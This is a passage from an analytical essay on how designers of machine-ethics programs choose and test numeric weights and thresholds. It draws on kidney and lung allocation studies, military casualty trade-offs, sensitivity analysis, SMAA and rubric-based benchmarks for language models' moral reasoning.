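If she asks three times about each and takes the majority answer, the chance rises to about 0.85. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) recommends this kind of repeated sampling so that an algorithm for allocating kidneys reflects deeply held views rather than fleeting ones.

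Repetition helps if the changes in people's answers are noise, but some of them may be improvements. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version of the kidney study, with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. The average rate of changed answers was between 6 and 20 per cent. Some participants came to rely more heavily on the feature they considered most important. The designer should prefer their early answers if they had got tired and stopped weighing everything, but their later ones if they had worked out what they thought. As Keswani and colleagues point out, she can't tell which happened from choices alone, so she also has to ask people for their reasons.

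The participants in these kidney studies were laypeople making hypothetical choices. Doctors or ethicists might be more consistent, especially in their own field, but the trolley experiments give a designer little reason to assume this without checking.

### Verdicts outside the sample

Even perfectly stable verdicts may not apply to the cases a program will handle. Half of the 20 people whom Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation used cut-offs or other non-linear rules for some features. Suppose an expert ignores a patient's drinking up to two drinks a day and counts it heavily above that. If the sample includes only light drinkers, the designer will find a weight of about zero, and the program will give almost no weight to drinking even in patients who have ten drinks a day.

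The experts may also all interpret a principle in a way that other people don't. For example, the Andersons' definition of a fully autonomous refusal requires freedom from outside pressure. A woman might refuse a drug that would prevent some harm because her family has decided against it and she wants her family to decide. An ethicist who applies the definition strictly may count the family's decision as outside pressure and enter +1 for autonomy, in which case MedEthEx will recommend trying to change her mind. Another ethicist, from a tradition in which families make serious medical decisions together, may regard the refusal as fully her own and enter +2, and the program will recommend accepting it.

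Collecting more verdicts from ethicists who share one reading would not reveal this problem, since the ethicists would all agree. Fitting separate numbers for each culture would help a little, but people within a culture disagree as well. It would probably be better to ask the patient how she wants to make the decision and enter her answer as a fact about the case.

Verdicts can also go out of date. Among the least stable participants in the larger kidney study, a model trained on one session usually made more errors over time, even though the study lasted only about two weeks. Anderson and Anderson accept that ethical consensus changes over longer periods, and want any framework to allow for updates.

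### Revising verdicts and principles together

Calibration treats the verdicts as fixed. The American philosopher John Rawls described an alternative in a 1951 article, and later called its goal reflective equilibrium. One starts with verdicts on particular cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and tests those principles on further cases. When a principle conflicts with a verdict, one may revise either. The process continues until the principles and verdicts fit together. Anderson and Anderson say this method inspired theirs, although they describe its aim as a principle that agrees with intuition.

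Suppose Ana's designer has settled on a beneficence weight of 4, so that relieving six hours of pain outweighs the promise by 12 to 10. The designer then asks the ethicist about two strangers who face three hours of pain each. The formula adds the hours together, so helping again scores higher, but the ethicist says Ana should keep her promise. In ordinary calibration, the designer would treat this as an error and look for other numbers. Reflective equilibrium instead requires the ethicist to explain her verdict. She might say that long pain is worse for one person than the same hours spread over two, and the designer would then change the scaling factor so that later hours count for more. Or the ethicist might realise that she had been picturing two trivial injuries, and withdraw her verdict.

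This approach deals with unstable verdicts better than averaging does. An ethicist who learns that she has given two answers to the same case can work out which one she stands by. The approach also partly answers Kim and colleagues, because she starts from moral claims she accepts herself rather than from a statistic about what ethicists think.

Two careful people can start from different convictions and end up with different formulas, both internally consistent. Someone can also abuse the method by withdrawing every verdict that conflicts with the program's output, so the designer should record each verdict that she or the ethicist drops, and why. The method is also slow, and it seems likely to determine the structure of a formula more often than the second digit of a weight.

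### An accountable body

Another approach is to justify a number by how an institution chose it. On this view, a weight can be legitimate even if no moral fact makes it correct, as long as an accountable body set it openly and people can challenge it.

In March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which maintains the US registry for matching organs and designs the allocation policies, began allocating lungs by an explicit weighted sum. The scheme, called continuous distribution, gives each candidate a score out of 100.

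| Consideration | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 25 |
| Expected survival after the transplant | 25 |
| Patient access (20 for children, 5 for past living donors) | 25 |
| Biological disadvantages that make a match harder to find | 15 |
| Efficiency of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 |

The network invited patients, clinicians and members of the public to compare the considerations in pairs, using the Analytic Hierarchy Process. A committee then looked at computer simulations of who would receive lungs under different weights. It published a proposal and took comments, and the network's board voted on it. The simulations were important because people who compare considerations in the abstract may not know what their answers imply for actual patients. Within months, the network found that candidates with blood type O were getting fewer transplants than it had intended,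 and it changed the points for blood type. It planned to extend the approach to other organs, but was still developing the kidney version in 2024.

The network can't show that urgency should get 25 points rather than 24, but it can show that it consulted the people affected, published the number, and corrected the formula when the results were bad. This is a good answer to the complaint that someone made the number up, but a weaker one to the complaint that the weights are unjust, because a fair procedure can still produce a bad result. Awad and colleagues, who want the public to help set such policies, acknowledge that a majority may impose its interests on a minority and that the public may be biased or poorly informed.

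The justification also applies only to a particular body and decision. A company that copied the 25 points for urgency into a program for allocating ventilators would be using the number without the consultation that supports it.

### When experts disagree

Experts can still disagree under each of these approaches, as they did in the military survey. The designer can average their numbers, replace a single parameter value with a range, or stop the program from answering. Suppose three ethicists would have Ana break her promise once the stranger faces more than four, five and ten hours of pain, respectively. With fidelity at 5 and each hour of pain counting half a point, these tipping points correspond to beneficence weights of 5, 4 and 2.

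| What the designer averages | Resulting weight | Ana helps if the pain lasts more than |
|---|---|---|
| The three weights | 3.67 | 5.5 hours |
| The three tipping points | 3.16 | 6.3 hours |
| The middle ethicist's answer | 4 | 5 hours |

The algorithm helps a stranger who faces six hours of pain if the designer averages the ethicists' weights, but not if she averages their tipping points. She would need a reason to choose one average over the other. Using the median ethicist's answer avoids this problem, because the same ethicist is in the middle on both scales.

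Averaging makes the most sense when experts make independent errors about the same thing, and less sense when they hold firm and opposing views. In the kidney case with patients A and B, 53 per cent of all answers favoured A, yet individuals gave their own usual answer 86 per cent of the time, so most had taken a side. A formula fitted to the pooled answers would treat the two patients as almost equal, which few participants consistently did.

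If the designer widens the weight to a range from 2 to 5, the program can answer whenever every weight in the range gives the same verdict. The verdict is that Ana should keep her promise below four hours and help above ten, and a person decides the cases in between. This represents the disagreement accurately, but a single eccentric expert can make the range so wide that the program is useless. The designer could ignore the most extreme answers, but she would then have to choose how many to ignore.

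The Andersons' rule that machines should act only where ethicists agree has much the same effect. However, a program must not confuse a dispute between experts with a tie between options. In the system that Awad and colleagues describe, one clause of a learned principle may favour an action while another favours the alternative. The system then ranks the two equally and treats both as acceptable. That is reasonable if the options are equally good, but not if half the experts think one of them is seriously wrong.

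Stopping is also sometimes impossible, as Hooker and Kim objected to the Andersons. A kidney has to go to somebody before it deteriorates, and Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients care who gets it even if the person choosing between them has no preference. For such decisions, whoever sets the weights should also announce in advance how to settle disputed cases, whether by the middle expert's answer, a vote or a lottery.

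## Testing a set of weights and thresholds

A designer who has settled on a standard, such as a panel's verdicts, can use the five steps below to test how far it supports her weights and thresholds. The steps can't show that the standard itself is sound.

### Step 1: Find the weights that the verdicts allow

Suppose a panel of experts judges two invented cases in which a commander can spare civilians only by accepting combatant casualties. The panel would spare 100 civilians at the cost of 300 combatant casualties, but not at the cost of 1,000. Let r be the weight of a civilian divided by the weight of a combatant. If the formula simply adds up casualties (a D of 1), the verdict at 300 requires 100r > 300 and the verdict at 1,000 requires 100r < 1,000, so

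3 < r < 10

Any ratio in this range is admissible, meaning that it reproduces every verdict the panel gave.

The range is narrow enough to settle some new cases. The last row below is the simplified village case.

| Civilians spared | Combatant casualties accepted | Verdict flips at a ratio of | Do the admissible ratios spare the civilians? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 2 | All do |
| 50 | 600 | 12 | None do |
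| 700 | 5,000 | 7.1 | Some do |

The designer may not know whether D should be 1, but in these cases it makes no difference. Changing D raises the bounds and the tipping points to the same positive power, and since they are all positive numbers, their order stays the same.

| | D = 1 | D = 0.85 | D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible ratios | 3 to 10 | 2.5 to 7.1 | 1.7 to 3.2 |
| 50 civilians or 100 combatants flips at | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
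| 700 civilians or 5,000 combatants flips at | 7.1 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 50 civilians or 600 combatants flips at | 12 | 8.3 | 3.5 |

This works only when each plan harms a single group. Suppose one plan causes 100 civilian and 1,000 combatant casualties, and the other causes 2,200 combatant casualties. If D is 1, the verdict changes at a ratio of 12, so the algorithm chooses the first plan at every admissible ratio. If D is 0.5, the verdict changes at about 1.5, so the algorithm chooses the second plan at every admissible ratio. The designer should put this case to the panel, because she could use their answer as evidence about D.

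She can use verdicts to bound a threshold in the same way, such as the number of lives that would justify a killing.

### Step 2: Test the program on held-out cases

The designer next runs the program on cases she didn't use for calibration. Suppose the panel would sacrifice 100 combatants to spare the 50 civilians, but not 600. A program with a ratio of 5 gets both cases right, but so does one with any other ratio from 3 to 10. The result supports the formula but not the choice of 5. To test that choice, she needs cases where the program's answer changes at some ratio between 3 and 10.

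A failure outside the range can show that the algorithm is missing a consideration. Suppose the panel would also accept 100 combatant casualties to spare 5 civilians. That verdict requires a ratio above 20, which contradicts the earlier limit of 10, and changing D doesn't help. No ratio will satisfy all the verdicts, so the designer should look for what the algorithm leaves out. For example, the experts may regard 100 casualties as a normal risk of war and 1,000 as the loss of a fighting force.

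She should use the held-out cases only once. If she adjusts the weights after seeing the results and retests on the same cases, they have become part of the calibration. She also needs enough cases, because a program that gets 16 out of 20 right could have a long-run success rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent.

### Step 3: Refit on a different sample

Suppose a second panel would accept 500 combatant casualties to spare 100 civilians, but not 1,500. Its ratio is then between 5 and 15, and ratios between 5 and 10 satisfy both panels. If the second panel would refuse even 200 combatant casualties, its ratio must be below 2, and no ratio satisfies both panels. The designer then knows that the panels disagree and that asking either one about more cases won't change that.

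If she changes the experts and the cases together, she can't tell which change moved the numbers. The Metric of Evil's designers had this problem when the share of the model's valuation given to civilian casualties fell from 90 to 51 per cent. A better test gives the old cases to new experts and some new cases to the old experts. She should also compare the verdicts that the two fits produce, since quite different weights can give the same verdicts.

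### Step 4: Vary the numbers and record which verdicts flip

In a sensitivity analysis, designers often change one parameter at a time by a small percentage. This can miss cases where the recommendation changes only if two parameters change together. Suppose the ratio is 5 and D is 1, so the program recommends the ground assault on the village. Raising the ratio to 6 doesn't change the recommendation, and neither does lowering D to 0.85, but if the designer does both, the program recommends the air strike. All four combinations are consistent with the panel's verdicts.

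She should therefore vary the parameters together, across the whole range that the verdicts allow. Varying a ratio of 5 by 20 per cent either way would cover only 4 to 6, and the verdict on the village would look settled. She should also vary the scores that people enter, because a one-point change in a patient's autonomy score can reverse MedEthEx's advice.

### Step 5: Compare the program with simple rivals

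A fitted formula should do better than methods that need no fitting. Equal weights match only two of the panel's four verdicts, which concerned 300, 1,000, 100 and 600 combatants, because they never spare the smaller group. A rule that always protects civilians also matches two. A ratio of 5 matches all four, so the experts' verdicts support giving civilians more weight but not absolute priority. But a designer who guessed 5 would have done equally well.

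The majority verdict provides two benchmarks for a fitted program. The first is the score from giving the most common verdict every time. If experts favour treatment in 70 of 100 cases, a program that always recommends treatment matches 70 per cent of their verdicts, so a fitted program that matches 75 per cent is only slightly better. The second is the score from giving the panel's majority verdict on each case, which is the highest score possible for a program that gives one verdict per case. If the experts split 60 to 40 on every case, that score is 60 per cent.

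### Reporting only the verdicts that hold

After these steps, the designer usually still has a range of possible weights. She has no more reason to choose the middle value, 6.5, than to choose 8. *Multiple criteria decision analysis with the SRF-II method to compare hypotheses* (2020), a study of new uses for a historic building, calls a recommendation based on just one of several compatible sets of parameters "meaningless and arbitrary to some extent".

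Instead, as with the three ethicists who disagreed about Ana, the program can answer only when every admissible weight gives the same verdict, and refer the other cases to people. To check this, it only has to test ratios of 3 and 10. The gap between two plans' totals changes at a steady rate as r rises, so if both ratios give the same verdict, every ratio between them does too. With more considerations, the program has to check the corners of the admissible region.

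Decision analysts use a related method called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which dates from 1998. The computer draws many sets of weights at random, ranks the options under each set and counts how often each option comes first. *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013) explains that a decision maker's stated preferences can narrow the range of possible weights before the draw, as the panel's verdicts did here. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) applies the method to country rankings, which also depend on disputed weights.

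SMAA gives more detail than a verdict of "unsettled", but its percentages depend on how the computer draws the weights. If every ratio from 3 to 10 is equally likely, the air strike wins in 41 per cent of draws. If instead every value of the civilians' share of the total weight from 75 to 91 per cent is equally likely, it wins in only 20 per cent. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) deals with the choice of this distribution. The panel's verdicts supply a range but no distribution, so a program that acted on the percentages would again rely on an arbitrarily chosen number. A verdict that every admissible weight supports doesn't depend on the distribution.

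Ranking options only where every set of weights gives the same order produces a partial ordering, a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. The economist Amartya Sen developed this idea in 1970 for comparing gains and losses between people. Even if Nero enjoyed watching Rome burn, we can say that the Romans' total welfare fell without knowing exactly how his pleasure compares with anyone else's suffering. Sen let the relative weights vary within limits and counted one outcome as better than another if its total was higher for every set of weights within those limits. With no limits on the weights, an outcome has to be at least as good for everyone and better for someone to count as better. Narrower limits allow more pairs to be ranked, and a single set of weights ranks them all.

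Two unranked plans are not equally good. If the village plans were equally good, a ground assault that harmed one fewer civilian would be better than the air strike. But a ground assault that harms 699 civilians is still unranked against the air strike, because the verdict still flips at about 7.2.

### Silence on the hardest cases

A limitation of this program is that it mostly answers questions people find easy and gives no answer to the ones where they want help. A program with a fixed ratio of 6.5 would answer the village case, but only because someone picked 6.5, and its recommendation would look as firm to users as any other.

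The program can also help without choosing a plan, by reporting that the air strike is the lesser evil only if a civilian counts for more than 7.1 combatants. The commanders can then debate whether a civilian should count for that much. The program may also be able to eliminate options. Suppose a third plan would harm 300 civilians and 4,500 combatants. It harms fewer civilians than the ground assault and fewer combatants than the air strike, but it is worse than both at every admissible ratio.

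The people who receive the case then decide it, and their decision can serve as a further verdict. If they choose the air strike and stand by that choice, the range narrows to between 7.1 and 10. This settles a later case whose answer flips at 6, since 6 is outside the range. Someone would need to review the decision first, because a hurried one should not bind later decisions.

The reply is weaker when the program can't wait for a person, for example because a kidney would deteriorate. The program then needs a default. Designers should also publish how many cases the program answers alongside how often its answers are right, because a program could avoid all mistakes by referring every case to a person.

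### Blind comparison with experts

A designer can also ask judges to compare the program's answers with experts' answers without telling them which are which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test of this kind in 2000, adapting Alan Turing's idea that a machine passes if a questioner can't tell it from a person. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and found some form of the test in only seven. In several of those, judges rated the models' answers at least as highly as people's. The Andersons' comparison of GenEth with five ethicists had a similar purpose.

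Hiding the source stops judges from marking an answer down because a machine produced it. But Allen and his co-authors saw that judges might recognize a machine because it behaved better than people do, so they considered asking which answer was more moral instead of which came from the machine. In 2016, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected that the test rewards successful imitation. They wanted designers to verify how a system reaches its decisions, so that someone can be held accountable for them.

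The test is also a poor way to choose weights. Programs with ratios of 4 and 9 disagree about the village, but each gives an answer that some expert might give, so judges could fail to identify either as the machine. Small trials also make the test easier to pass. A judge who guesses at random on 40 pairs will get between 14 and 26 right about 96 per cent of the time, and a judge who is slightly better than chance at spotting the machine could easily score in that range.

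### Judging the reasoning

Snoswell and colleagues think that researchers rely too much on verdicts. All but one of the papers they surveyed asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer, such as the judgement of experts or paid online workers. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning.

Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people reach different answers on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, so there is usually no single correct verdict for a machine to match. Combining people's answers doesn't produce one, because the result depends on how they are combined. We expect other people to be reasonable, but we don't demand that they share our moral views, and Snoswell and colleagues would hold a machine to the same standard. In their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons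 for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes.

A weighted formula meets some of these demands more easily than a language model does. The weights it reports are the ones that produced the verdict, whereas none of the 69 papers checked whether a model's stated reasons were the actual basis for its verdict. The formula also gives the same verdict to cases with the same scores. But "a civilian has a weight of 5" is an adequate reason only if someone can explain why the weight is 5.

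Snoswell and colleagues also complain that in nearly all the test cases, someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts, which they compare to doing 99 per cent of the model's work. This criticism applies even more to a formula, because a person has to supply every score. A designer could test this step by giving several users the same raw description and comparing the scores they enter.

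Verdicts still matter. A program that recommends sacrificing 700 civilians to spare one soldier has failed, even if its reasoning is careful. Someone has to decide which verdicts fall within the acceptable range, and clear cases like this one are the obvious place to start.

### Rubrics with weights of their own

Researchers often grade reasoning with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and must decide how much each criterion counts. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), automated graders typically weight all the criteria equally. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) shows how equal weighting can go wrong, using a question about the capital of France. A wrong answer scores higher than one that correctly names Paris because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing.

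In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) let experts set the weights. They recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to carry on when a climber shows signs of altitude sickness. An answer earns 3 points for summarising the conflict between the research and the climber's safety, earns 2 for noting the risk to grant funding, and loses 3 for recommending that the team leave the climber behind with a colleague.

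The experts chose each weight from a scale of −3 to +3, excluding zero. A weight of +3 marks a criterion "without which the response is fundamentally flawed or incomplete", and +1 marks a "nice-to-have" detail. A second expert reviewed each rubric, checked whether similar criteria together had too much weight, and could propose different weights. This gives each weight a better basis than one designer's guess. But the levels are only ordinal, like the Andersons' grades, and the formula treats +3 as exactly three times +1, so three nice-to-have details can make up for a flaw that the experts called fundamental.

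Chiu and colleagues tested the rubrics as a whole. Experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality about 30 of the dilemmas, and the scores differed significantly between the levels. Good arguments for opposite conclusions scored about the same, 0.53 and 0.55, so the rubrics don't seem to favour one side. These results are useful, but rubrics with equal weights might have produced similar ones.

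The weights may not matter much. About 79 per cent of the criteria have a weight of +2 or +3. The +3 criteria make up 33 per cent of the list and 44 per cent of the total weight. Half of the dilemmas are intended for public release, so anyone could use them to rescore the models with equal weights, or with levels of 1, 4 and 9, and see whether the ranking changes.

The wording of the criteria affects the scores. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had one language model rewrite criteria that it judged too narrow and another review the changes. This process altered 44 per cent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same answers. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original rubrics understated the models' ability. That may be right, but looser criteria are also easier to meet. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, met 4,013 of the 4,581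 rewritten positive criteria, slightly more than the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. The new wording may therefore separate good reasoning from mediocre reasoning less well.

In *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer much less support for their weights. They grade answers by four measures of textual similarity to an expert's opinion, with weights such as 0.5386 and 0.0768. They based these weights partly on their own ranking of 20 answers and partly on an Analytic Hierarchy Process table that they don't justify. One entry in the table is 12, although Saaty's scale stops at 9. This method isn't precise enough to support weights with four decimal places.

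### Choosing the numbers to get the answer

A commander who wants the air strike on the village can set the ratio at 8, and one who wants the ground assault can set it at 5. Both ratios reproduce all of the panel's verdicts, so a check against those verdicts will not show that either commander chose the ratio to get the result they wanted. Reed and colleagues warned about this kind of manipulation.

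Some recent software lets users set such weights directly. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) describe a debate program in which an adjudicator scores arguments for logic and for ethics, and the user decides how much each score counts. They report that the adjudicator's value system determined the overall course of the debates. They make the settings explicit so that people can study their influence, which is sensible in research, but someone who needed a particular conclusion could adjust the same settings to try to get it.

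The simplest safeguard is to fix the weights and thresholds before anyone knows which case they will be used to decide, much as medical researchers register their analysis before they see a trial's results. People who want a particular verdict should not set the values. If the values need to change, the operators can record the old and new values and the reason, rerun past cases to see which verdicts change, and apply the new values only to later cases. They should also record the versions they rejected, since anyone who tries 50 sets of weights has a good chance of finding one that gives the desired answer.

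Publishing the numbers lets outsiders check them, especially if the designer also states the trade-offs they imply. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* gives an example in which an injury scores −10 and a death −100. This makes ten injuries equal to one death, which the paper says does not match intuition. Few readers would notice the problem from the scores alone.

An auditor can also use SMAA in reverse, to find which weights would put a given option first. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes this calculation. If every ratio from 3 to 10 is equally likely, the ratios that favour the air strike average about 8.6. The auditor can then ask whether the commander who ordered the strike has valued civilians that highly in other decisions.

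Even when the weights are fixed, people can change the score by adjusting the other inputs. A planner who knows that D is below 1 can lower the score by describing two raids as one operation, and a user who knows the weights can mark an intended harm as merely foreseen. *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026), a preprint about using drones to keep birds off runways, therefore calls for both the optimisation and the moral judgements behind it to be open to scrutiny. For a program like the Metric of Evil, someone other than the planner would have to enter the facts, or at least check them.
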